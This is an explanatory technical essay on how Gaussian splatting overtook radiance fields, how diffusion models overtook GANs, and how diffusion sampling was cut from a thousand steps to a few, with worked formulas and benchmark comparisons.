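Mip-NeRF 360 was no longer the most accurate radiance field when splatting appeared. Four months earlier, *Zip-NeRF* (Barron, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2023) had combined it with the grids of Instant-NGP. Instant-NGP reads its grids at single points, but a pixel covers a cone that widens with distance, so fine detail turns jagged. To prevent this, Zip-NeRF takes six samples within each segment of the cone and fades out any grid whose cells are too small for those samples. It also smooths the training signal for the proposal network, which in Mip-NeRF 360 could miss thin objects at some distances.

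On the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, Zip-NeRF scored 28.54 dB, compared with 26.43 dB for a plain combination of the two methods it builds on. Zip-NeRF trained in 53 minutes on eight V100 GPUs, 24 times as fast as Mip-NeRF 360. The first splatting results were 1.3 dB lower, or about 36% more squared error, than those of Zip-NeRF, the best radiance field at the time.

Splatting was also clearly faster than Zip-NeRF, the stronger rival. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Deformable Beta Splatting*, timed both on a single RTX 6000 Ada GPU. Zip-NeRF took 5 hours 29 minutes to train and about five seconds to render a frame, while splatting took 21 minutes to train and rendered 116 frames a second. Splatting therefore rendered about 630 times as fast, equivalent to 16 years of hardware progress, though at lower quality.

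Rivals took 21 months to close the quality gap. *NerfBaselines* (2024), which reran published methods under one test procedure, measured Zip-NeRF at 28.52 dB and Mip-Splatting, a refined version of splatting, at 27.50 dB. Mip-Splatting trained in 25 minutes, compared with five and a half hours for Zip-NeRF.

Much of the catching up came from better training. The original rules for cloning and splitting Gaussians depend on hand-tuned thresholds. *3D Gaussian Splatting as Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Kheradmand, Rebain and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the Gaussians as random samples, with arrangements that match the photographs being more probable. The method adds random noise to the positions of faint Gaussians so that they spread through the scene. It moves any Gaussian whose opacity falls below 0.005 to the location of a more opaque one, then lowers the opacities there and adjusts the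 sizes so that the image barely changes. If three faint Gaussians move to one with an opacity of 0.95, all four get an opacity of 0.53, because their combined opacity is then 1 − 0.47⁴, or about 0.95.

On seven of the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, this method scored 29.89 dB and the original 29.30, with the same number of Gaussians. It also depended much less on the starting point cloud. When both started from random positions, it scored 29.72 dB and the original 27.89. In one indoor scene, it slightly exceeded the original's quality with 300,000 Gaussians instead of 1.5 million.

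Choi, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Efficient multi-view training for 3D Gaussian Splatting*, found another weakness in splatting. It usually renders just one image in each training step, whereas NeRF mixes rays from many photographs, so splatting's updates are noisier. Their renderer draws parts of several views in each step with modest overhead.

Liu and colleagues then passed Zip-NeRF in January 2025 by changing the shape of the blob. A Gaussian is smooth everywhere and never quite reaches zero, so it blurs sharp edges, and the program has to cut it off at some distance. Their replacement is

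B(x) = (1 − x)^β, for x between 0 and 1

where x is the squared distance from the centre, suitably scaled. The function ends exactly at x = 1. Training adjusts β for each blob, from a flat disc with a hard edge to a narrow peak, and it starts from a value that closely resembles a Gaussian. The method scored 28.60 dB on the nine Mip-NeRF 360 scenes after 16 minutes, and 28.75 after 22 minutes. The first score is only 0.06 dB above Zip-NeRF's published figure, which is hardly a difference, but it took about one twentieth of the training time. Popping remained.

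### Smaller models and other shapes

Liu and colleagues' blobs also take less memory. Their colour model, a base colour plus two adjustable highlights, needs 15 numbers instead of 48. Each blob takes 27 numbers in total instead of 59, and the average scene shrinks from 797 to 356 MB.

Another line of work stores fewer Gaussians and predicts the rest. Scaffold-GS places anchor points in the scene, each with a list of 32 numbers, and small networks turn these into Gaussians as the camera moves. In *SOGS*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) cut the list to 16 numbers by exploiting correlations between them, and raised PSNR on the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes from 27.50 to 27.85 dB. They distinguish this from file compression, which makes a scene quicker to download but doesn't reduce the memory the model uses while it runs.

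Some newer methods also combine neural networks with splatting. *RadSplat* (2024) uses a radiance field to guide the Gaussians and renders more than 900 frames a second. *Splat the Net* (2025) replaces each Gaussian with a tiny neural network that the program can still splat, and reports similar quality with substantially less memory.

Game engines and industrial software work with explicit geometry, so a list of blobs fits into them more easily than a network's weights. Liu and colleagues cite uses in virtual reality, film production and the reconstruction of moving scenes. Choi and colleagues describe a noticeable shift among researchers from NeRF to splatting, including for scene editing and generation.

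The newest rivals keep the fast projection onto the screen but drop the overlapping blobs, which would remove the cause of popping. *SimpleTet* (Beliansky, Ding and colleagues, 2026) fills the scene with tetrahedra, which are pyramids with four triangular faces. The tetrahedra share faces and never overlap, so the program can sort them into their true order. In three test scenes, small errors in the mesh caused the sort to put about 0.06% of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order.

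Earlier designs of this kind used extra components to cope with the mesh changing abruptly when its corners move. Radiance Meshes, for example, trains an Instant-NGP-style network alongside the mesh. Beliansky and colleagues just rebuild the mesh every ten steps and continue training. On the 15 outdoor scenes of Tanks and Temples, their method scored 25.06 dB after 37 minutes of training, while Radiance Meshes scored 23.75 dB after more than five hours on the same type of GPU.

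### Reconstructing a scene in one pass

Every method so far fits one scene at a time, starting almost from nothing. One-pass, or feed-forward, models instead train on many scenes. The trained model then takes photographs of an unseen scene and outputs its Gaussians without any fitting (*AA-Splat*, 2026). What it has learned from other scenes also helps when there are few photographs.

Before splatting, pixelNeRF and its successors already predicted radiance fields in this way, but they rendered slowly, according to *WildSplat* (2026). pixelSplat instead predicted Gaussians from pairs of photographs. GS-LRM and similar models used large transformers, and Long-LRM extended the approach to 32 photographs. NoPoSplat did not require known camera positions, and *InfiniSplat v2* (2026) lists models that build a scene from a single image.

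Many recent models build on networks trained for a related task. AnySplat learns about cameras and shapes by distillation from VGGT, a transformer that predicts both from ordinary photographs. *OctreeSplat* (2026) leaves such a network unchanged and trains further layers on top of it to place the Gaussians.

*ZipSplat* (2026) is a one-pass model that takes up to 128 photographs and no camera positions. On ScanNet++, a collection of cluttered indoor rooms that it had not trained on, it beat the original form of splatting by 3.26 dB, which is less than half the squared error. On the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes it scored 1.40 dB below fitted splatting. The newest fitting methods score about 1.5 dB above the original on those scenes, so it probably trails the best of them by more.

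We would expect this pattern if the advantage comes from learned knowledge. In a cluttered room, many surfaces appear in only a few photographs, and a model trained on other rooms can make a good guess about them. In the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, where the camera circles one spot, the photographs already determine most of the scene.

One-pass models also tend to waste Gaussians. Most of them predict one for every pixel of every photograph, so the total grows with the resolution and the number of views, as *ATSplat* (2026) points out. With 128 photographs of 500 × 500 pixels, that makes 32 million Gaussians, while fitting a scene usually produces one to five million. *F4Splat* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to estimate how many Gaussians each region needs, so a user can choose the total without retraining. Most one-pass models also assume that a surface looks the same in every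 photograph, so photographs taken in different light remain a problem.

### Does scaling return?

Extra compute does little for a single fitted scene, because once the photographs have determined the scene, there is little left to learn from them. Liu and colleagues gained 0.15 dB by training for 22 minutes instead of 16.

One-pass models can benefit from more compute, since a larger model can learn from more scenes. *ForeSplat* (2026) and *ATSplat* both describe a line of work that enlarges the transformers in these models. In this respect the field has begun to resemble language modelling, where a single training run takes a lot of compute and each later use takes little.

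Whether training the model is worthwhile depends on the number of scenes. If training takes 10,000 GPU-hours and saves 40 GPU-minutes of fitting per scene, it saves more GPU time than it uses after 15,000 scenes. A property website might reach that number, but a film crew scanning a single set would benefit only if someone else had already trained the model.

These models have improved with scale, but the gains reported in 2026 also come from new methods, such as placing Gaussians according to the detail in a scene or reusing a network trained for another task. Most published comparisons are between different designs, so they do not separate the effect of size from that of design and cannot be used to calculate a compute multiple. The clearest sign of a return to scaling would be a single design that keeps improving as its training compute grows, until it beats fitting even on densely photographed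 scenes. By mid-2026 that had not happened on the Mip-NeRF 360 collection.

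## How did diffusion models overtake earlier image generators?

Unlike a radiance field, which reproduces a photographed scene, an image generator makes new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Until 2021, generative adversarial networks (GANs) made the most realistic pictures. Diffusion models then overtook them, although a GAN held the best score on the main benchmark for most of 2022.

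### Generative adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced a method that trains two networks together. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph. Each training step adjusts D to increase

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

and adjusts G to lower the second term. If D gives a real photograph 0.9 and a generated one 0.2, the sum is −0.33. If D can't tell them apart and gives both 0.5, the sum falls to −1.39.

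*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls this a minimax game, because one network minimises the quantity that the other maximises. In theory, the game settles when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. The proof assumes that training can change the two functions directly, but real training changes the parameters of neural networks, so there is no guarantee that the game will settle.

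GANs often failed in practice too. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, note that training often collapsed unless researchers chose the settings carefully. GANs also failed to reproduce some kinds of image in their training data, because the generator's loss rewards each image that passes as real but does not directly penalise missing kinds. Dhariwal and Nichol compared samples from BigGAN-deep, the strongest GAN of the time, with real photographs. The samples included no close-ups of ostrich heads, no single flamingos and no tench without a person holding the fish.

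### How FID scores a generator

A new image has no correct answer to compare it with, so PSNR is no use here. The standard measure is FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares two whole collections. A program runs the generated images, usually 50,000 of them, and the real ones through an image classifier called Inception-V3 and records the network's internal features for each image. It then computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each collection:

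FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the FID is 0.25, entirely because the generated images vary less than the real ones.

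FID is only a rough guide to human judgement, and small differences in software change it. Researchers therefore often also report precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones.

The hardest common test was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which cut the best FID at 128 × 128 pixels from 18.65 to 7.4, partly through training at a larger scale than anyone had used before. The larger scale also brought new instabilities. At 256 × 256 pixels, the later BigGAN-deep had an FID of 6.95 and a precision of 0.87, but a recall of only 0.28.

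### Adding noise to an image

Diffusion models date from 2015, but they made no high-quality images until Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, presented the version that researchers call DDPM. Training begins by destroying images. One noising step is

x_t = √(1 − β_t)·x_{t−1} + √β_t·ε

where ε is random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The amount of noise, β_t, rises evenly from 0.0001 at step 1 to 0.02 at step 1,000. The first factor shrinks the image slightly so that the total variance doesn't grow.

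DDPM rescales pixel brightness from the usual range of 0 to 255 to a range of −1 to 1, so a brightness of 204 becomes 0.6. If the random draw is ε = −0.5, the first step gives √0.9999 × 0.6 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.595, or a brightness of about 203.

The program doesn't have to go through every step in turn. With ᾱ_t as the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t, it can jump straight to any noise level:

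x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε

| Step t | Weight of the image, √ᾱ_t | Weight of the noise, √(1 − ᾱ_t) | Pixel value if ε = −0.5 | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.595 | 203 |
| 250 | 0.724 | 0.690 | 0.089 | 139 |
| 500 | 0.280 | 0.960 | −0.312 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.000 | −0.496 | 64 |

By step 1,000 almost nothing of the original remains.

### Predicting the noise

For each training example, the program picks an image, a random step t and random noise for every pixel, and computes the noisy image. The network receives the noisy image and t, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error

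|ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)|²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. In the example at step 250, the correct answer is −0.5. If the network predicts −0.4, the squared error is 0.01. Solving the formula for x_0 with that prediction gives 0.505, so the network's estimate of the original brightness is 192 instead of 204.

A diffusion model trains without an opposing network, and its target doesn't change during training, so training is much steadier than a GAN's. Every training image also contributes to the loss, so a model that cannot reproduce some kind of image has a higher loss.

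The theory behind diffusion gives each noise level its own weight in the loss. Ho, Jain and Abbeel got better images by dropping the weights, which shifts effort from removing faint noise to the harder task of removing heavy noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs, this lowered the FID from 13.51 to 3.17.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeats one calculation for t = 1,000 down to 1:

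x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t·z

Each sampling step subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise with standard deviation σ_t, except at the last step. A single jump from pure noise would give a blurry average of many possible images. With small steps, the large features appear first, and later predictions can build on them.

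DDPM needed 1,000 passes through its network to generate each batch of images, whereas a GAN needs one. Generating a batch of 128 images at 256 × 256 took 300 seconds on a Google TPU v3-8, which is about as powerful as eight V100 GPUs. Later methods cut the number of steps sharply.

### Catching up with GANs, 2020–2021

On CIFAR-10, DDPM's FID of 3.17 narrowly beat the 3.26 of StyleGAN2 with ADA, a GAN also trained without class labels (lower is better). Training DDPM took 10.6 hours on a TPU, equivalent to about 3.5 days on one V100 GPU.

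DDPM was well behind on larger images. Dhariwal and Nichol at OpenAI closed that gap 11 months later with a redesigned network called ADM. Like DDPM, it used a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, passing details between matching stages. They added more attention layers, which relate distant parts of the image to each other, and used building blocks from BigGAN.

The table compares the FID and training compute of these models with those of the GANs. LSUN is a collection of photographs sorted by subject. The GAN figures for ImageNet are rough conversions from another type of chip, and the DDPM compute is calculated from its published speed and number of steps.

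| Diffusion model | Test | FID | V100-days | GAN | GAN's FID | GAN's V100-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | LSUN cats, 256 × 256 | 17.1 | 76 | StyleGAN2 | 7.25 | 115 |
| ADM | LSUN cats, 256 × 256 | 5.57 | 92 | StyleGAN2 | 7.25 | 115 |
| ADM | LSUN horses, 256 × 256 | 2.57 | 116 | StyleGAN2 | 3.84 | 130 |
| ADM with guidance | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 4.59 | 962 | BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 128–256 |
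| ADM with guidance and an upsampler | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 4.93 | 126 | BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 128–256 |
| ADM with guidance and an upsampler | ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 7.59 | 198 | BigGAN-deep | 8.43 | 256–512 |

An upsampler is a second diffusion model that enlarges small images made by the first.

Most of the gain on LSUN came from the method. From DDPM to ADM, the FID on cats fell by two thirds while compute rose by about a fifth. ADM also beat StyleGAN2 with 20% less compute, so its compute multiple over StyleGAN2 is above 1.25. The exact multiple is unclear because a single StyleGAN2 run doesn't show how its results change with compute.

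Redesigning the network also lowered FID more than training it for longer. On ImageNet at 128 × 128, training the basic network for 1,200,000 steps instead of 700,000 lowered its FID from 15.33 to 13.21. The redesigned network reached 12.19 after 700,000 steps, though each of its steps may have taken somewhat more compute.

The largest ImageNet model used more compute than the GAN. Without an upsampler, ADM needed 393 V100-days to pass BigGAN-deep, and further training to 962 V100-days lowered its FID from 6.49 to 4.59. The version with an upsampler came close to that score with an eighth of the compute.

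### Guidance

Without guidance, ADM scored 10.94 on ImageNet at 256 × 256, worse than the GAN. Guidance pushes each denoising step towards images that clearly match the requested class. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate classifier on noisy images. At each step, they calculated which small change to the image would most raise the classifier's probability for that class, then shifted the image in that direction with strength s.

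In effect, guidance multiplies the probability of each image by p^s, where p is the classifier's probability for the class and s is the guidance strength. If one image has p = 0.9 and another has p = 0.5, guidance raises the first image's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 1.8 at s = 1 and about 357 at s = 10. High strength therefore gives typical, convincing images but few unusual ones. For ADM at s = 1, precision rose from 0.69 to 0.82 and recall fell from 0.63 to 0.52, still nearly twice BigGAN-deep's. Raising s to 10 reduced recall to 0.32 and worsened the FID from 4.59 to 9.11.

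The classifier took 46 of the 962 V100-days, so about 5% more training compute cut the FID by more than half. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) removed the classifier altogether. One network learns to predict the noise both with the class label and without it, because training leaves out the label at random. Generation then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, no label) + s·(ε_θ(x_t, label) − ε_θ(x_t, no label))

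If a pixel's predictions are −0.3 without the label and −0.5 with it, s = 1.5 gives −0.6. Each denoising step needs two predictions. The label can be a sentence, so the method also works for text prompts.

The leading diffusion models of 2021 and 2022 beat BigGAN-deep on ImageNet only with guidance. It improved their scores, where lower is better, from 10.94, 10.56 and 9.62 to 4.59, 3.60 and 2.27. BigGAN-deep scored 6.95.

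### Latent diffusion

ADM worked directly on pixels, and generating 50,000 images took about five days on an A100 GPU. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) argued that most of this work went into details that people can barely see. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and the other reconstructs the image from it. They then trained a diffusion model to denoise latents. The autoencoder turns the finished latent into an image in one pass.

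In the main latent diffusion model for ImageNet, an autoencoder compressed a 256 × 256 image with three colour values per pixel (196,608 numbers) into a 64 × 64 × 3 latent (12,288 numbers). After two million training steps on one GPU, a model that worked on pixels had an FID 38 points worse than one whose latents were an eighth as wide and high as the image. When the latents were 1/32 as wide and high, the autoencoder lost too much detail. Latent diffusion still uses part of the GAN method, because a discriminator helps train the autoencoder.

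The guided latent model reached an FID of 3.60 on ImageNet with 400 million parameters, compared with 4.59 and 608 million for guided ADM. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, count 104 billion operations per pass for the latent model and 1,120 billion for ADM, and estimate training compute as three times that figure per training image. By this rule, the latent model took about 6.6 × 10^19 FLOP to train and ADM about 1.7 × 10^21, or 26 times as much. The latent figure leaves out the autoencoder, which developers train once and reuse. This gain came entirely from the method, because the latent model achieved a better FID with less compute.

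GANs kept the lead on narrower subjects. On LSUN churches, ProjectedGAN had an FID of 1.59 and latent diffusion 4.02 (lower is better), though latent diffusion had higher recall, at 0.52 against 0.44.

In February 2022, GANs retook the lead on ImageNet, nine months after diffusion models first took it. *StyleGAN-XL* (2022) describes how StyleGAN3 trained badly on such varied images and became unstable at high resolution. The improved version grew the network in stages, used features from pretrained image classifiers, and borrowed classifier guidance from diffusion. At 512 × 512, it matched ADM's best score after 400 V100-days of training, compared with 1,914 for ADM. At 256 × 256, its FID was 2.30, well below latent diffusion's 3.60.

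### Transformers made scale pay again

Diffusion models retook the benchmark in December 2022, when Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer. Their diffusion transformer, or DiT, cuts the latent into small square patches and treats each one as a token. A 256 × 256 image becomes a 32 × 32 latent, which 2 × 2 patches divide into 256 tokens. Halving the patch width quadruples the number of tokens and at least quadruples the compute, but barely changes the number of parameters.

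"Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers" reports training 12 models, which needed between 0.3 and 118.6 billion operations per pass. Models that used more operations consistently had a lower (better) FID. A small model with fine patches and a larger model with coarse patches did about equally well when their compute was similar, so parameter count alone was a poor guide to quality. Training remained stable at every size with the same settings, which GAN developers could not count on when they enlarged a model.

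Extra compute helped only if it went into a model of the right size. Small models trained for longer fell behind large models trained for fewer training steps. More denoising steps didn't make up for a small network either. One model with 1,000 denoising steps used five times as much compute per image as a larger model with 128, and still had a worse FID.

The largest DiT needed about as much compute per pass as the latent U-Net, but it trained on far more images. Its FID was 2.55 after 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP of training, about three times the U-Net's total, and 2.27 after 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about ten times the U-Net's total. Tripling DiT's training lowered its score, but the whole drop from the U-Net's 3.60 can't be attributed to compute because the two designs also differed.

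DiT's FID score, where lower is better, beat StyleGAN-XL's by only 0.03 at 256 × 256, and at 512 × 512 the GAN was still ahead, with 2.41 to DiT's 3.04. The GAN also used only about 1.6 trillion operations per image, while 250 guided DiT steps used about 59 trillion. DiT had slightly better recall at both resolutions. Its greater advantage was that developers could expect a better model from more compute, without having to find new tricks to keep training stable.

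### Text-to-image systems in 2022

The public first encountered diffusion through systems that generate images from text descriptions. Rombach and colleagues added cross-attention, which lets each part of the latent use the words of the prompt, and trained a model with 1.45 billion parameters on captioned images from the web. With guidance, it had an FID of 12.63 on MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. GLIDE, a diffusion model from OpenAI, scored 12.24 with 6 billion parameters, and Make-A-Scene, which generates an image token by token, scored 11.84 with 4 billion. A GAN called LAFITE scored 26.94, but it had only 75 million parameters, so its score is weak evidence of what a large GAN could have done.

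OpenAI's lead with DALL·E 2 lasted about a month. OpenAI published its paper on the model in April 2022, and Google published one on Imagen, also a diffusion model, in May. In June, Google introduced a strong rival to diffusion with Parti, which generated images token by token and kept improving as it was scaled up to 20 billion parameters. Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model whose parameters anyone could download, came out in August.

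### GANs and token-by-token generators in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since rebuilt GANs with newer network designs. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) presented R3GAN, which uses a loss that scores generated images relative to real ones. With this loss, training provably converges once it is near the solution. This stability let the researchers drop most of the tricks used in earlier GANs, and R3GAN competed with the best models of its size.

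GANs still do well for their size. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), they typically have 100 to 200 million parameters, while diffusion models have 400 to 700 million and token-by-token transformers 1 to 4 billion, for comparable or slightly better FIDs. The GANs in that review had the best scores on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 128 × 128, but diffusion and token-by-token models did relatively better at higher resolution.

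GANs have also lost their advantage of generating an image in one pass. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports a one-pass model with an FID of 1.61 on ImageNet at 256 × 256. The model uses 87 billion operations per image, about one eighteenth as many as StyleGAN-XL, which scores 2.30. Other one-pass models listed in *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) score between 1.29 and 1.63. These scores come from different papers, with different networks and training data, so small gaps between them mean little.

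Autoregressive generators, which produce an image token by token, have done better in products than their parameter counts would suggest. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was a diffusion model, but the image generator the company built into GPT-4o in March 2025 is autoregressive. Hybrids are also common. Latent diffusion combines a diffusion model with an autoencoder trained partly like a GAN, and DALL·E 2 could use a transformer to produce a summary of the image before a diffusion model generated the pixels.

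Rankings of commercial systems rarely help compare methods. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous outputs, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered the image ranking in 11th place in late November 2026, the highest of any Chinese model, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). These votes reflect the whole product, including its training data and compute.

Diffusion's advantage in variety has held up better than its lead in FID. *CADMA* (2026) tested 11 generators on ImageNet at 256 × 256 and scored how much of the real data each one covers. Diffusion models averaged 0.708, GANs 0.527 and token-based models 0.515. GANs also showed more mode collapse, with a median of 0.057 against 0.041 for diffusion. Newer GANs covered more than BigGAN. With only 11 models, the averages depend heavily on which ones the test included.

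## How were a thousand denoising steps cut to a few?

When diffusion models first matched GANs on quality, they were still far slower to run. DDPM needs 1,000 passes through its network to make an image, while a GAN needs one. Those passes have to run one after another, so extra GPUs can make more images at once but can't finish a single image sooner.

*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) compared the sampling speeds of DDPM and a GAN on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU. DDPM took about 20 hours to generate 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 1.4 seconds each. The GAN took less than a minute for the whole set. Generating 50,000 images of 256 × 256 pixels would have taken DDPM nearly 1,000 hours, or more than a minute each.

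### Longer jumps with the same network

DDIM, the method Song, Meng and Ermon proposed, needs no new training. The training loss compares predicted and real noise at one noise level at a time and doesn't depend on how the image reached that level. The trained model can therefore generate images using only some of the 1,000 levels.

Write a_t for the weight of the image at step t and b_t for the weight of the noise, so that x_t = a_t·x_0 + b_t·ε. DDIM uses the network's noise prediction ε̂ to estimate the finished image, then mixes the same noise back in at a lower level s:

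x̂_0 = (x_t − b_t·ε̂) / a_t

x_s = a_s·x̂_0 + b_s·ε̂

The pixel in the DDPM example has an original value of 0.6 and noise of −0.5. At step 500 the weights are 0.280 and 0.960, so the pixel's value is −0.312. With a perfect noise prediction, a jump to step 250 would give the correct value, 0.089. If the network predicts −0.4 instead, the estimate of the original falls to 0.26 and the jump gives −0.09. Dividing by a small a_t, here 0.280, turns a modest error in the noise into a large one in the image. Short steps limit the error because the network makes a new prediction after each one.

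DDPM also adds new random noise at every step, and a short schedule has too few steps to remove it. DDIM adds none, so the starting noise fully determines the final image. The table gives FID on CIFAR-10 for the same trained network.

| Denoising steps | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 9.99 | 32.72 | 133.37 | 367.43 |
| DDIM | 4.04 | 4.16 | 4.67 | 6.84 | 13.36 |

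A variant of DDPM with less added noise did better with few steps, scoring 41.07 at 10 steps, but DDIM still beat it at every number of steps tested. DDIM made images 10 to 50 times as fast, with a small loss of quality.

If no random noise is added along the way, the path from noise to image is the solution of an ordinary differential equation, which gives the direction of travel at every point. DDIM moves in a straight line from each point, as the simplest numerical methods do. Better methods estimate how the path bends. *DPM-Solver* (2022) applied such a method to existing diffusion models and got good images in about 10 passes. A variant scored 4.70 on CIFAR-10 with 10 passes, and DDIM needed 50 to match that.

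Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, used Heun's method, which takes a trial step, then redoes it using the average of the directions at its start and end. With a better training recipe, this gave their model, EDM, an FID of 1.97 with 35 passes. Their changes also improved the FID of an existing ImageNet model at 64 × 64 from 2.07 to 1.55 without retraining it.

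Solvers become inaccurate below about ten passes because the path bends too much between steps. The 2025 paper *Are First-Order Diffusion Samplers Really Slower?* compared five solvers, whose FIDs were between 22.35 and 50.00 in one test with four passes.

### Progressive distillation

Getting below ten passes meant training the network to make longer jumps, an approach known as step distillation. Salimans and Ho (2022), in *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models*, did this by repeated halving:

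1. Train a diffusion model in the usual way. This is the first teacher, and it generates images with DDIM in N steps.
2. Copy its parameters into a student.
3. Add noise to a training image and let the teacher take two DDIM steps from there.
4. Train the student to reach the same point in one step.
5. Make the student the new teacher, with N/2 steps, and repeat.

The student still predicts a clean image, but its target is no longer the training photograph. If the teacher's two steps lead from x_t to x_s, the target is

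x̃ = (x_s − (b_s/b_t)·x_t) / (a_s − (b_s/b_t)·a_t)

which is the one prediction that takes a DDIM step from x_t to x_s. In the example, suppose the teacher stops halfway, at step 375, and there predicts noise of −0.45. Its estimate of the original rises from 0.26 to 0.35, and the pixel reaches −0.06 at step 250. The student has to get there from −0.312 in one jump, so its target is 0.32, between the teacher's two estimates.

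This target is easier to learn than the photograph. Many photographs could have produced the same noisy image, so an ordinary diffusion model predicts a blurry average of them, while the teacher's two steps from that image always give the same result. The method therefore depends on DDIM, whose steps aren't random. Two of DDPM's random steps combine into a distribution that one such step can't reproduce.

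Starting from 1,024 steps, the successive students take 512, 256, 128 and so on, reaching 4 after eight halvings. On CIFAR-10, Salimans and Ho started from 8,192 steps, so reaching 4 took eleven halvings. The FID there rose from 2.57 with 8 steps to 3.00 with 4, 4.51 with 2 and 9.12 with 1. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the halving typically stops at one to four steps. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) traces the fast samplers of text diffusion models to the same procedure.

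### Why each halving adds error

Every student after the first learns from another student and copies that teacher's errors. It also adds errors of its own, because training never brings the loss to zero.

The task also gets harder with each halving. The student has to do in one pass what its teacher does in two, with a network of the same size. This is easy early on, because two neighbouring steps out of 1,024 are almost identical, but by the end the two steps are very different. Working at only a few noise levels does free some of the student's capacity. On CIFAR-10, halving from 8 steps to 4 added 0.43 to the FID, from 4 to 2 added 1.51, and from 2 to 1 added 4.61.

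A third source of error is the division by a_t. With fewer steps, more of the denoising happens at heavy noise, where a_t is close to zero, and fewer steps remain to correct a mistake. With one step, the input is pure noise and a_t is zero, so a prediction of the noise contains no information about the image. Salimans and Ho therefore trained their networks to predict the image itself, or a combination of image and noise.

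*Accelerating Diffusion Sampling with Classifier-based Feature Distillation* (2022) attributes the poor results of few-step students to the pixel-by-pixel loss. Matching every pixel works well when the student takes many steps, but a student that takes only a few struggles to do it, and learns better by matching the features a classifier extracts from the image.

### Consistency models

*Consistency Models* (Song, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2023) replaced the chain of students with a single student, which learns to jump from any point on a denoising path straight to the image at its end. All points on one path lead to the same image, so the model's outputs for neighbouring points should match.

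Training adds noise to an image, and a trained diffusion model takes one solver step to a slightly less noisy version. The student maps the noisier version to an image and learns to match the image that a slowly updated copy of itself produces from the less noisy version. A network that always returned a blank picture would satisfy this rule perfectly, so the design forces the student to return its input unchanged at the lowest noise level. From there, it learns correct outputs at progressively higher noise levels.

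The method can also work without a teacher. The program then adds the same noise to a photograph at two neighbouring strengths, and the loss measures the difference between the model's two outputs. With or without a teacher, the trained model can improve its image by adding some noise back and denoising it again in one step.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 pass | CIFAR-10, 2 passes | ImageNet 64 × 64, 1 pass | ImageNet 64 × 64, 2 passes |
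|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive distillation | 8.34 | 5.58 | 15.39 | 8.95 |
| Consistency model with a teacher | 3.55 | 2.93 | 6.20 | 4.70 |
| Consistency model without a teacher | 8.70 | 5.83 | 13.0 | 11.1 |

Both distillation methods used the same type of teacher, Karras and colleagues' EDM, which reached an FID of 2.04 on CIFAR-10 with 35 passes and 2.44 on ImageNet with 79. With one pass, consistency distillation's FID was less than half that of progressive distillation, but still much higher than the teacher's. GANs also remained better with one pass, with FIDs of 1.85 for StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10 and 4.06 for BigGAN-deep on ImageNet.

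### One-step generators in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers developed the consistency idea further. *FlowConsist*, a 2026 paper, describes the common principle as learning to map between different times on the same path. MeanFlow, for example, predicts the average direction over a stretch of the path, whereas an ordinary diffusion model predicts the direction at a single point. By refining only the training objective, *FlowConsist* lowered the one-pass FID on ImageNet at 256 × 256 to 1.52.

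Another group of methods compares the student's images as a set with real ones instead of following paths, so no single output has a fixed target. In *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) first train a network to remove noise of one fixed strength, then train it until its images match the distribution of real ones in the features of a pretrained network.

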